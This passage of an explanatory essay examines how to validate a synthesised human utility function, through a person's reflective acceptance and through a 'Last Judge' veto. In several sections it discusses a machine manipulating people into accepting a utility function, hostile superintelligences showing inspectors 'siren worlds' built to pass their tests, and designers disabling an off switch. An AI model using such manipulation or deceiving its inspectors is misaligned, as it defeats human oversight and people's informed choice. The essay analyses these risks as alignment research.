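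## Acceptance by the person after hearing the arguments

A more demanding standard than immediate acceptance counts U_H as right if the person would accept it after considering the arguments on both sides. First reactions can be mistaken. For example, someone whose U_H favours giving up visits to an ill, quarrelsome brother will probably reject it at first. After hearing that the visits exhaust the brother too, they might come to agree, or they might find better reasons for refusing.

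### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls, building on work by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, called the end point of such reflection a reflective equilibrium. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, revise whichever they trust less, and continue until new considerations no longer change their minds. This gives special reason to treat their final opinion as what they really think.

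Armstrong doesn't want U_H to be a reflective equilibrium. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple preferences reach equilibrium easily, and so does complete indifference, so aiming for it encourages people to give up whatever is hard to reconcile. He would also be suspicious if people with very different preferences all arrived at the same equilibrium, because the process would have to discard most of what distinguished them. (A moral realist might see the same agreement as a sign that they had found the truth.)

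His example is an imaginary version of himself who wants to become more compassionate. Each version extends its compassion further and wants the next to go further still. One version values insects as much as humans, a later one values rocks as much as humans, and the last removes humans because of the damage they do to mountains. Every version approves of its successor, but the original would be appalled by the last one.

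Armstrong's remedy is to tie each step to the starting point, for instance by requiring that the present person also approve of the change. His interviewer suggested that this is only a bias towards one's present self. Armstrong replied that one has to choose some set of preferences, and that future ones could be almost anything, since enough pressure could probably turn him into a Nazi. He would accept an average of his present preferences and his "reasonable" future ones, but he would have to define "reasonable" partly by his present standards.

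### Arguments that trump other arguments

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2019) precisely defines what someone would think after considering the arguments. The paper is written for decision analysts, professional advisers who help a client to decide. The client wants to make up their mind about a set of propositions, such as "job B ought to rank above job A". An argument is anything that can support a proposition or undermine such support.

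An argument supports a proposition if the person thinks they should endorse the proposition when the argument holds. One argument trumps another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. Only the person's own opinion counts, so a fallacy can trump a sound argument if the person finds it convincing.

These opinions can vary with the person's mood and with what else they have heard. Cailloux and Meinard use the word "perspective" for everything that determines how the person would react to arguments at a given moment. An argument is decisive if no other argument trumps it in any perspective. A proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it. It is untenable if each argument for it has a decisive counterargument that trumps that argument in every perspective. The person's deliberated judgement consists of all the justifiable propositions.

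Suppose someone expects rain because the forecast predicts it. They then hear that forecasts are often wrong, and think this trumps their argument. Next they hear that forecasts are right more often than wrong, and think this trumps the objection. Nothing trumps this reply. The original argument isn't decisive, because the objection trumped it in one perspective, but a longer argument that includes the reply may be. If it is, "It will rain tomorrow" is part of the person's deliberated judgement, even if they have never heard the longer argument and currently deny that it will rain.

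The definition of a deliberated judgement depends on which arguments it includes. Cailloux and Meinard allow either those available around the time of the decision or all those that anyone could ever raise. If only the available arguments are included, the judgement can change when somebody thinks of a new one. Including all possible arguments prevents this, but then nobody can find out what the judgement is.

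### What an analyst can observe

Cailloux and Meinard call an analyst's model valid if the propositions it supports are exactly those that make up the person's deliberated judgement. Nobody can observe this directly, because to establish that an argument is decisive, the analyst would have to take the person through every perspective they could have. A person who could consider them all would probably not need an analyst.

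The analyst can only present two arguments and ask whether the second trumps the first. The answer shows only whether it does so from the person's current perspective. A single "yes" can therefore prove that the first argument is not decisive, but repeated "no" answers cannot prove that it is decisive, however many there are.

Cailloux and Meinard's operational criterion requires only answers of this kind. The table applies the criterion to the three jobs, of which the equally weighted U_H ranks job B first. The quoted arguments are invented.

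| What the criterion requires | The job example |
|---|---|
| The person agrees that the model's argument supports its conclusion | "B leaves seven hours a week for your family and still pays 70 thousand" supports putting B first |
| If the person thinks an objection trumps that argument, the model contains a reply that they think trumps the objection | "B has the longest commute" meets "You could work from home four days a week" |
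| For every argument that supports a conclusion the model rejects, the model contains a counter-argument that the person thinks trumps it | "A pays the most" meets "A leaves only two hours for your family"; "C leaves the most time" meets "C's three extra hours cost 20 thousand a year" |

Suppose the person answers that three more hours a week are well worth 20 thousand a year. The model then has no working counter-argument to job C and fails the test. The failure also shows that the problem is the value the scale put on an hour.

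Designers could generate the supporting arguments automatically. In one of Cailloux and Meinard's examples, a gardener chooses between carrots, lettuce and pumpkins, and the analyst turns the scores into sentences explaining why carrots rank first. Other researchers have written programs that do this for more complicated formulas. But a U_H that covers only 1,000 outcomes implies 499,500 pairwise comparisons. The person can argue about a few of them, or about the general rules behind them, and has to trust the rest.

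The person may also reject the rules. Defenders of utility theory have claimed that people find the arguments for its rules convincing once they understand them. Psychologists tested this claim in the 1970s. Cailloux and Meinard consider the experiments inconclusive because the results depend on how the experimenters worded the arguments and whether they presented counter-arguments.

### When passing the test is enough

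A model can pass the operational test without being valid. Cailloux and Meinard's first theorem gives four conditions that rule this out:

- **Answerability:** if the person wavers over whether one argument trumps another, some further argument trumps the first of the two. Mood alone never changes their view.
- **Closure under reinstatement:** if a decisive argument always trumps an objection, the person will accept a new version of the original argument that does everything the old one did, is immune to that objection, and is open to no new ones.
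- **Bounded width:** no argument faces infinitely many counter-arguments.
- **Bounded length:** no chain of arguments, each trumping the next, goes on for ever or round in a circle.

Under these conditions, every proposition is either justifiable or untenable, some model passes the test, and every model that passes is valid. Chains of objections end, so there are arguments that nothing trumps. Each argument faces a finite number of objections, so building replies into it one at a time eventually answers them all.

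The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model passes but supports an untenable proposition. Some decisive argument always trumps the model's supporting argument, so the model must contain a reply that trumps the decisive argument, which is impossible. Suppose instead that a model passes but omits a justifiable proposition. It must then contain a counter-argument that trumps the decisive argument for that proposition, which is also impossible.

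Cailloux and Meinard admit that the four conditions are "quite heroic". They imagine a politician deciding whether to promise more public spending on biodiversity, so that it ranks above foreign relations in the budget. A large survey suggests that voters would support this. Her analyst finds two objections in the literature and a reply to each. The first objection is that the survey's measure is very rough, and the reply is that people's preferences about biodiversity are probably rough too, so exact figures would mislead. The second is that biodiversity is too abstract to value, and the reply is that abstract ideas influence many people's decisions. If she accepts both replies, and if no other objections exist, the theorem implies that the promise belongs to her deliberated judgement. But other objections certainly exist, because any rewording of the complaint about roughness counts as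 another one. Some badly worded arguments may also confuse her into thinking that one argument trumps a second, the second trumps a third, and the third trumps the first.

The second theorem applies the conditions only to a smaller set of clear arguments, provided that this set covers the topic. The set covers the topic if every argument outside it is unnecessary, either because it is trumped by an argument in the set that survives the set's decisive arguments, or because such arguments can replace it. A thousand rewordings of one objection are then not a problem if a few replies trump them all, and muddled arguments outside the set can form cycles. The analyst has to test the model only against objections from the set.

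This is a large improvement, but somebody still has to establish that the set covers the topic, and an analyst who has missed an important argument won't know it. Cailloux and Meinard suggest treating the conditions as assumptions about how the person reasons, as hypotheses that researchers could test on many people, or as rules that the person agrees to follow. For example, a person might promise not to let their mood affect how they judge an argument. If they later regret the promise, the process fails. Following such rules makes a person's answers more orderly, but it can't supply an argument that nobody has thought of. The paper is theoretical, and Cailloux and Meinard acknowledge that the framework's potential depends on people putting it into practice.

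### Hearing the arguments in a different order

In *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (2023), Cailloux revises the framework to record how people react to sequences of arguments. He imagines teachers choosing between classical lessons and a "flipped classroom", in which students learn the material at home and use the lesson to work on it. One teacher favours the flipped classroom if he hears argument 1 and then argument 2, but opposes it if he hears them in the reverse order. The analyst can try only one order, because nobody can make the teacher forget what he has heard.

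In this version, an argument is decisive if it convinces the person whenever it is one of the last two they have heard, whatever came before, so it still convinces them after any single reply. The person's deliberated preference is the option that a decisive argument favours. Two decisive arguments can't favour different options, since someone who heard one straight after the other would have to choose both.

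Cailloux calls a theory indicative if, given some of a person's reactions, it narrows down what their preference after deliberation could be. He shows that when there are at least two arguments, no indicative theory is verifiable, meaning no possible set of observations would prove it. The claim that U_H matches someone's preference after deliberation is indicative, so their acceptance of U_H can't prove it.

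Observations can refute some theories. For example, one teacher who hears argument 1 and still prefers classical lessons refutes the theory that argument 1 convinces everybody. But nobody can refute the theory that at least one of arguments 1 and 2 would convince a particular teacher if he heard it alone, because nobody can test each argument alone on the same teacher. Cailloux left open whether there is always a true theory that is both indicative and open to refutation.

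Designers could present the arguments to a simulated copy of the person in every order, resetting the copy each time. If the copy's verdict depended on the order, the designers would have reason to distrust a single conversation with the real person. If it didn't, they would still need evidence that the copy responds to arguments as the person does, and agreement on survey questions is weak evidence of that.

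### When two incompatible conclusions are both justifiable

Cailloux and Meinard's 2019 definition allows a deliberated judgement to contain contradictory propositions. If two equally credible forecasts disagree and the person knows of no other relevant argument, both "it will rain" and "it won't rain" are justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard don't consider this person incoherent, because the arguments support both equally well. They think part of an analyst's job is to reveal such situations.

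Suppose there are decisive arguments for a person to rank job B above job C, and also to rank C above B. No utility function can be valid for this person, because none can rank each job above the other. Giving both jobs the same utility doesn't help, because that implies they are equally good. If they were, adding 100 a year to B's salary would put B ahead, and the person may deny that it would.

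This person may well say yes if shown a U_H with B on top and asked only whether they accept it. They might also have said yes to a U_H with C on top. The operational criterion would detect this problem, because it requires a counter-argument to every argument for C, and a decisive argument for C can't be countered. Anyone who uses acceptance as a check should therefore present the rival rankings as well.

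### Stopping when no new intuitions arise

Lawrence Phillips's 1984 paper *A theory of requisite decision models* gives a rule for when to end the discussion. It calls a model requisite if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The analyst builds the model with the people who have the problem. When a result makes them uneasy, they look for what is missing and revise the model. They also vary its assumptions to see what difference this makes. They stop when no new intuitions arise.

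Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, gives the example of a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70 per cent of the company's revenue, and for 11 months the board had rejected every proposal to redesign it. Phillips and the managers built a decision tree, a diagram of the possible choices and their uncertain consequences, which favoured the redesign. Several directors disputed its probabilities and financial estimates, so they tried their own. *Requisite decision modelling*, a case study of the same decision, reports that they made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead, which took three changes together. No director believed all three, so the board approved the redesign.

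The directors could accept the conclusion without agreeing on the numbers. A person who is unsure of their own numbers can also accept a conclusion. Job B ranks first for a range of income weights, so someone who can't say exactly how much money matters to them can still accept B if they are confident their weight is in that range.

Phillips later added another sign that a model is requisite: the decision-maker no longer feels uneasy. He noticed this while working with Robb Wilmot, the head of a computer company who had £200 million to allocate to research. Wilmot changed the model's assumptions, disliked the result and went back to the original model. He then tried other changes and suddenly announced that he knew what to do, though Phillips never found out what he decided.

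This evidently helped Wilmot, but his relief is weak evidence that the model was right. People who revise a model whenever it makes them uneasy will end up with one they accept. Wilmot may have discovered what he wanted, or he may have adjusted the assumptions until they supported what he already intended to do. Unease can also fade because people are tired.

Phillips's 1984 paper recommends including people with varied views, making good use of adversarial argument, and having a neutral specialist. These precautions make it less likely that a group will run out of intuitions too early. The paper also proposes validating a requisite model with a second one, but then somebody has to decide when the second is good enough.

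### Refusing whatever a machine has worked out

Armstrong thinks almost everyone has at least a weak preference for rejecting any U_H that a machine imposes on them. He told the Future of Life Institute that this was one of the two conceptual problems that worried him most, and he compares it to Kurt Gödel's self-referring statements. No synthesis can satisfy a preference against having one imposed. Adding the preference to the inputs only produces another U_H, which the person has the same reason to reject.

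A refusal like this is not evidence about whether the values in U_H are wrong. Cailloux and Meinard's method can partly separate objections to the values from objections to their source, because it involves asking about reasons. "A machine calculated this" might trump "your utility function ranks B first", but it has no obvious bearing on "B gives you five more hours a week with your family than A". If the person accepts all the reasons for B and still refuses the ranking, they probably object to where it came from. With the person's consent, the designers could also run a blind test, in which the person judges several rankings without knowing which came from U_H.

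But the designers shouldn't treat every such refusal as noise. Armstrong groups these refusals with preferences about how something comes about, such as wanting to win a game by a clever move rather than just win. Someone may want to choose their own job even if a machine would choose a better one. In that case, acting on U_H without asking the person can be wrong even if U_H describes the jobs correctly.

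### Acceptance that somebody has engineered

Armstrong suggested that a machine might subtly move people towards a fairly safe U_H to overcome these rebellious impulses. Their acceptance would then be worthless as evidence, because a machine that can lead someone to accept one U_H could presumably lead them to accept another. The reader who objected proposed letting people rebel and change their U_H if they think that is what they want. Over time, they might learn that being capricious doesn't serve them well. Their refusals would remain informative, but the approach works only if people can recover from their mistakes.

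A machine can manipulate people without lying. If it can predict how the teacher in Cailloux's example reacts, it can get either answer from him by choosing which argument to present first. Armstrong noticed a similar danger in his own procedure. Many people would like to believe any theory that sounds convincing to them, however long it takes to explain. If the synthesis treated this wish as a meta-preference, it would allow the long persuasion that one-step hypotheticals are supposed to exclude. Armstrong suggests that the wish might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing. But if a person would accept any of several incompatible utility functions after hearing the right arguments, their acceptance of one is little reason to prefer it to the others.

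Cailloux and Meinard's definition partly guards against manipulation. It includes the arguments that a manipulator leaves out, so an argument that convinces people only because nobody answers it isn't decisive. But the test itself still relies on whatever arguments the analyst presents. A second adviser assigned to argue against U_H would make it harder to leave arguments out, especially if the person could choose which adviser to hear first.

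### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Some philosophers have proposed full-information accounts of what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, describes a person's good on these accounts as roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the ways her life might go. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two powerful intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge. These are presumably that what is good for someone should be able to motivate them, and that people judge better when they know more. Loeb nevertheless thinks we should reject these theories.

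Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, because no single viewpoint seems able to take in every life a person might lead. People's limitations shape what they can value, and the fully informed self doesn't have those limitations. For example, someone who has never thought of leaving their village may value its customs in a way that they couldn't if they also remembered living in ten cities. An adviser with all these memories would no longer know what village life is like for somebody who has only ever lived there.

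Rosati also questions why anyone should defer to their fully informed self. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports her objection that these accounts identify a person with their current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Someone may have an ideal that conflicts with what currently motivates them. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals can count as part of a person's motivations. Armstrong's procedure similarly includes meta-preferences. Beaulieu's reply addresses conflicts between ideals and other motives, but not Sobel's doubt that a fully informed viewpoint is possible.

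Cailloux and Meinard's standard is more modest, at least if it covers only the arguments available at the time. It requires the person to weigh arguments, not to imagine every life from the inside, which nobody could do. But arguments may not convey what experience would teach. Someone without children might accept every argument for job A, with its two hours a week for family, and discover after having a child that they would rather have taken job C. The questioner can reduce this problem by arranging a trial week in each job and conversations with people who have chosen differently, but nobody can arrange a trial of parenthood, which is the experience this person would need in order to judge.

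## Whether a judge outside the synthesis can reject its result

Designers who can't rely on the person's own acceptance could ask somebody else to inspect U_H and reject it if it would lead to disaster. This judge needs a standard for what counts as a disaster, but Armstrong noticed that the definition of U_H seems to rule out any such standard.

### The argument that no standard is left

His puzzle amounts to an argument with four premises:

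1. The procedure builds U_H from all of the person's preferences.
2. Any standard for calling U_H a disaster is somebody's preference.
3. If the standard is the person's own preference, it belonged among the inputs, so U_H already takes it into account.
4. If the standard is somebody else's preference, using it to reject U_H overrides the person.

If all four are true, a judge can only repeat what U_H already contains or impose somebody else's wishes.

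Armstrong deliberately leaves some of the person's preferences out of the synthesis. He sets aside some self-referential preferences that contradict themselves. He also accepts meta-preferences about how the synthesis should work, but not about what its result should look like. For example, someone can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but can't ask for U_H itself to be simple. A person who wants a simple U_H can therefore judge it by a standard that the procedure excluded.

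The claim that every standard is a preference is nearly right. The exception is that U_H can be wrong about a fact, such as whether the person is afraid of a dark alley, and anyone can point this out regardless of their own preferences. But whether the consequences of that error are a disaster still depends on what somebody cares about.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes a similar point about a different proposal, that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Critics might object that most people are too rotten for anyone to act on their wishes. Yudkowsky replies, "By comparison to what?" He argues that the critics must be imagining something better, and that since a human mind produced that idea, the procedure should draw on whatever produced it. He nevertheless considers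 giving somebody a veto, because a procedure can work as designed and still not do what its designers planned.

The weakest premise is that U_H already accounts for the person's own standard. Armstrong's procedure adds up preferences about the world, so many small ones can outweigh a large one. Suppose someone's wish not to abandon their ill brother has a weight of 10, and twelve small pleasures have a weight of 1 each. Together, the pleasures outweigh the wish by 2, although the person may have meant the wish as a limit that no number of pleasures could override. The person may also not have had this standard when the procedure ran, because U_H describes them as they were then, before they reacted with horror to what it recommends.

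Overriding the person is sometimes acceptable. A bigot has a bigoted U_H, and the neighbours who would suffer from it have a reason to stop a machine from acting on it. Refusing to start the machine also takes less from the person than starting it with somebody else's preferences, because it lets them go on living as before. Armstrong expects designers will have to override people to some extent, since few people have thought deeply about preference synthesis. He asks designers to notice when they do this.

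His own reply to the puzzle is that some considerations no longer serve their purpose when designers turn them into ordinary inputs. One is the fear of a siren world, an outcome that looks irresistibly attractive to anyone who inspects it but hides something terrible. As an input, this fear might become a preference against outcomes that seem deceptive. But a siren world doesn't seem deceptive, so it would satisfy that preference.

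Another example is the argument that people lose little by having incoherent preferences. If that is true, designers can safely reproduce more of the inconsistent detail in a person's preferences. The procedure could give some weight to a meta-preference for more detail, but this would leave out the condition "if the argument is right", which doesn't depend on how strongly anybody feels about the argument.

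This reply allows for an outside standard but does not specify one. Armstrong recommends that designers choose a few criteria, make them precise, and check U_H against them, or have a machine do so during the synthesis. He wants to keep the criteria few because he thinks most preferences should be inputs to the synthesis.

### Debugging and injecting

When a judge rejects a result, the designers will probably want to change the procedure. They may be debugging it, so that it does what its specification says, or injecting preferences, by adding their own judgements about what people want. Armstrong warns that injecting preferences often feels like debugging.

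His example is a program that detects clickbait. The programmers collect examples, train a neural network on them, and adjust its settings until the classifications look decent. Clickbait means articles that people are likely to click on without really wanting to read, and the programmers decide which articles those are. Each time they correct the program, they add some of their own understanding of other people.

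The three-job example illustrates both kinds of change. Suppose the program ranks job C first with 0.84 and gives job A, which pays the most, a score of zero. The designer is suspicious and finds that someone typed job A's income as 9 thousand instead of 90 thousand. Correcting the figure puts job B back in first place with 0.56. This is debugging, because anyone with the job offers and the specification would make the same correction, whichever job they liked best.

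Suppose that the program correctly ranks job B first, but the designer feels that no parent should give up three hours a week with their children for money. The designer changes the scale, dividing each value by its maximum, and job C now ranks first. This is injecting, because the designer made the change based on their own view of family life. The person may share that view, but the designer should ask them.

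In both cases, the designer made the change because the output looked wrong, so we can't use that reaction to tell debugging from injecting. It helps to ask whether the designer could justify the change to someone who didn't know which job it favoured.

Armstrong doesn't object to programmers injecting some of their own judgements. People understand one another in similar ways, so many of these judgements will be widely shared. But some won't be, and judgements that work in familiar situations may fail in strange ones. For example, a designer might dismiss the sorting robot's odd concern about the conveyor belt as a mistake and delete it, which would remove the robot's only reason to consider stopping the strange objects.

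### Yudkowsky's Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggests the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the outcome of the procedure before the AI acts on it. The judge returns a single bit, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. A judge of U_H would also need to see what a machine acting on U_H would bring about, since nobody could learn much from a list of utilities.

The judge can reject the result but not change it, because Yudkowsky doesn't want a few people to decide humanity's future. In his view, programmers who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would in effect be taking over the world, but they are free to refuse to take part or to shut the process down.

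Yudkowsky argues that rejecting the result leaves humanity no worse off than before. That is true only if nothing else is about to go wrong, and he expected other people to build dangerous AI. Rejecting one person's U_H usually does less harm, because that person can still choose a job in the ordinary way.

A Last Judge who is easily shocked can be dangerous even with only the power to veto. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Some abolitionists would have been glad that slavery had ended, but most would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He expects that any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, so a Last Judge can't treat their own horror as proof of a disaster.

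Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they inspect the outcome, they may reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to inspect it, they may miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips. Inspecting the outcome lets them debug the procedure, but it also lets them inject their own values.

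As a compromise, the article proposes letting one person look at the result and tell the programmers only yes or no. It suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. This would stop the judge from explaining what they disliked and so guiding the next attempt. But the programmers would also lose information they need for repairs, since they couldn't tell whether the judge saw paperclips or just unfamiliar customs.

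### When vetoes become steering

A judge who can reject one result after another is choosing among them. Selecting one option out of n conveys up to log₂ n bits of information. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers at least three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Searching through sixteen designs for one they liked would give them 4 bits, and he calls this kind of search gerrymandering. He would prefer that they treat a first failure as a reason to rethink their whole strategy.

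Repeated rejection also makes it harder to trust the design that finally passes. Arbital warns that a design that passes after a dozen attempts would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". Suppose, for illustration, that a judge accepts every good design and catches 95 per cent of the bad ones. A design that passes is then good about 95 per cent of the time if half of all designs are good, but only about 17 per cent of the time if one in a hundred is.

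The number of rejections is evidence about how often the method produces good designs. The chance of eleven rejections in a row is about 0.03 per cent if half the designs are good, and about 51 per cent if one in a hundred is. So when the twelfth design passes, the designers should suspect that their method rarely produces good designs and that the judge has missed a flaw in this one.

People may also stop listening to a judge who keeps rejecting results. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes sensible designers whose off switch keeps triggering while a rival team prepares to launch something worse. They decide that the switch is probably faulty and disable it. They may be wrong about the switch, even if their fear of the rival is reasonable.

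Arbital suggests another kind of judge, a machine's estimate of what the project's contributors would decide if they knew and understood more. These idealised contributors could only approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the machine would try a second version that leaves out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power. If they rejected that too, the machine would shut down.

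An idealised judge should be harder to shock, but may share the synthesis's mistakes. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* gives the example of Steve, whose idealised self is supposed to hold the veto. Because of a false assumption about what a human mind is, the machine idealises something that only resembles Steve. The resulting judge knows it didn't start from a human and feels uneasy about stopping a plan that humans began, so it approves. The real Steve doesn't object because he never noticed the false assumption.

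A simpler version could happen with U_H. If the designers left commuting out of both U_H and the idealised judge, the judge would miss the omission, though an ordinary person might notice it at once.

### Outcomes that look better than they are

Armstrong's siren worlds could fool even an honest and careful judge. He imagines a hostile superintelligence that can only choose which possible futures to show people. It would look for a future that passes every test the inspectors might think of and hides as much suffering as possible where they won't look. If such futures are possible, an unrestricted search for whatever looks best can find them even without a hostile superintelligence.

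The search may also find futures that hide nothing terrible but whose main strength is that they impress inspectors. Armstrong illustrates this with a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after people who are independently happy, and the other controls lifelike puppets. The puppets will probably score higher on any agreed test of happiness, because their controller can make them do whatever the test rewards, while happy people don't spend their days proving their happiness to a possible observer.

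Suppose a judge scores a million possible outcomes from 0 to 1 according to how good they look. Ten score 0.99 but are bad, a thousand score 0.90 and are good, and the rest score lower and are mediocre. The judge inspects some outcomes at random and picks the one that looks best.

| Outcomes inspected | Chance the pick is bad | Chance the pick is good | Chance the pick is mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
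| 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Searching more outcomes helps at first, because a small sample may contain no good ones. Past a certain point it does harm, and a complete search always returns one of the ten bad outcomes. A judge who instead checks the outcomes in random order and takes the first that scores at least 0.90 gets a good one 99 per cent of the time. A reader suggested this rule to Armstrong, who thought it better than picking the best of a random sample.

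These results assume that good outcomes scoring 0.90 are a hundred times as common as bad ones scoring 0.99. If the bad ones were a hundred times as common instead, taking the first acceptable outcome would nearly always be a mistake. Another reader objected that claims about narrower searches need an explicit assumption of this kind. Armstrong thinks siren worlds are rare because they have to meet very specific conditions, which is plausible but doesn't establish the ratio of good outcomes to bad ones.

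He also suggests searching only among outcomes that depend on realistic decisions. Twenty-five important yes-or-no choices lead to about 33 million futures, few enough that a siren world is unlikely to be among them. This fails if one of the choices is to switch on a machine that searches for whatever will impress the inspectors.

A Last Judge is fairly safe from this problem when reviewing a single U_H built without regard to the judge's tastes. The risk is greater if designers keep adjusting the procedure until the judge is delighted. Picking the best-looking of a million results would apply about 20 bits of selection, compared with the 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky allows. Better inspection doesn't remove the danger, because searching for results that pass will also favour those that exploit flaws in the new tests.

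### Whether failure is easier to recognise than success

Giving a judge only a veto makes most sense if people can recognise a failure more easily than they can certify a success. There is reason to expect this, because one terrible consequence is enough to reject U_H, but approving it with confidence would mean checking every consequence. For example, the question about five dinner parties in one week alone revealed a flaw in a function that had predicted every earlier answer correctly.

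Yudkowsky recommends a similar asymmetry inside his procedure, which should need less confidence to forbid an action than to take one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the same paper he is less sure that this rule belongs in the initial design, because it might make early mistakes too hard to undo.

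But recognising failures isn't always easy, since the visitors from 1800 would have rejected improvements and the inspectors of a siren world would approve a catastrophe. People also notice some kinds of failure more readily than others. Armstrong distinguishes losing something precious for ever from falling far short of the best possible outcome. A utility maximiser might regard these as equally bad, but people mind the loss much more. A judge would probably reject a future without friendship, but might approve a pleasant future that was a thousandth as good as it could have been.

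A written list of disasters would make the judge's decisions less dependent on mood, but whoever writes it may make mistakes. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A mistaken entry does less damage on a list used to veto results than as a machine's goal, since the worst it can do directly is block a good U_H. The list is also more useful as a final check than as a target for optimisation, because a machine told to satisfy it could find outcomes that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

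Armstrong doubts that there could be an indescribable hellworld, a terrible world whose badness nobody could explain to us. If he is right, every disaster has some true description that would lead a reasonable judge to reject it, but the judge still has to hear that description. Armstrong mentions the possibility of an AI that acts as devil's advocate, and a judge could ask such an AI for the worst true account of what U_H would bring about.

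### The argument from rough approximation

Armstrong has another argument for expecting no obvious disasters. A real machine would have to approximate U_H with a function he calls V_H. V_H would probably be far from U_H by most formal measures, but he argues that a world optimised for V_H would still rank highly according to U_H.

Armstrong imagines a machine that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. We can easily see that most people's preferences don't favour total loneliness, and a very intelligent machine could see it too, so it would reject the plan as a bad approximation of U_H. He finds it hard to think of a failure that people would recognise as incompatible with U_H but a smart machine would not, though he warns that such arguments need care.

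A commenter objected that the synthesis seemed to be separate from the AI. If a fixed algorithm produces a utility function and the designers then give it to the machine, the machine can't use its intelligence to improve the function. A machine told to maximise V_H could understand that people hate loneliness and still have no reason to act on it.

Armstrong replied that he had been discussing the value of approximating an ideal. The commenter took this to mean that the machine's goal is to do what the ideal synthesis would recommend, and that it uses its intelligence to work this out. On this reading, the objection no longer applies, and the machine should avoid failures that people could recognise as departures from U_H. This doesn't rule out a flaw in U_H itself. If the ideal synthesis favoured loneliness, a more intelligent machine would carry out that mistake more accurately.

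The commenter then asked how designers could give a machine this goal, and how anyone could be confident that the ideal synthesis captures what people care about. Armstrong answered the first question by saying that designers would give the machine a way of connecting concepts to the world, a definition of what they want, and valid methods of approximation. He answered the second by saying that much of his proposal argues for this, especially the part about avoiding disasters. He added that both points needed more research. The part about avoiding disasters is also where he raises the puzzle about standards and calls a Last Judge a sensible precaution, so he doesn't rely on the synthesis alone to prevent a bad U_H.
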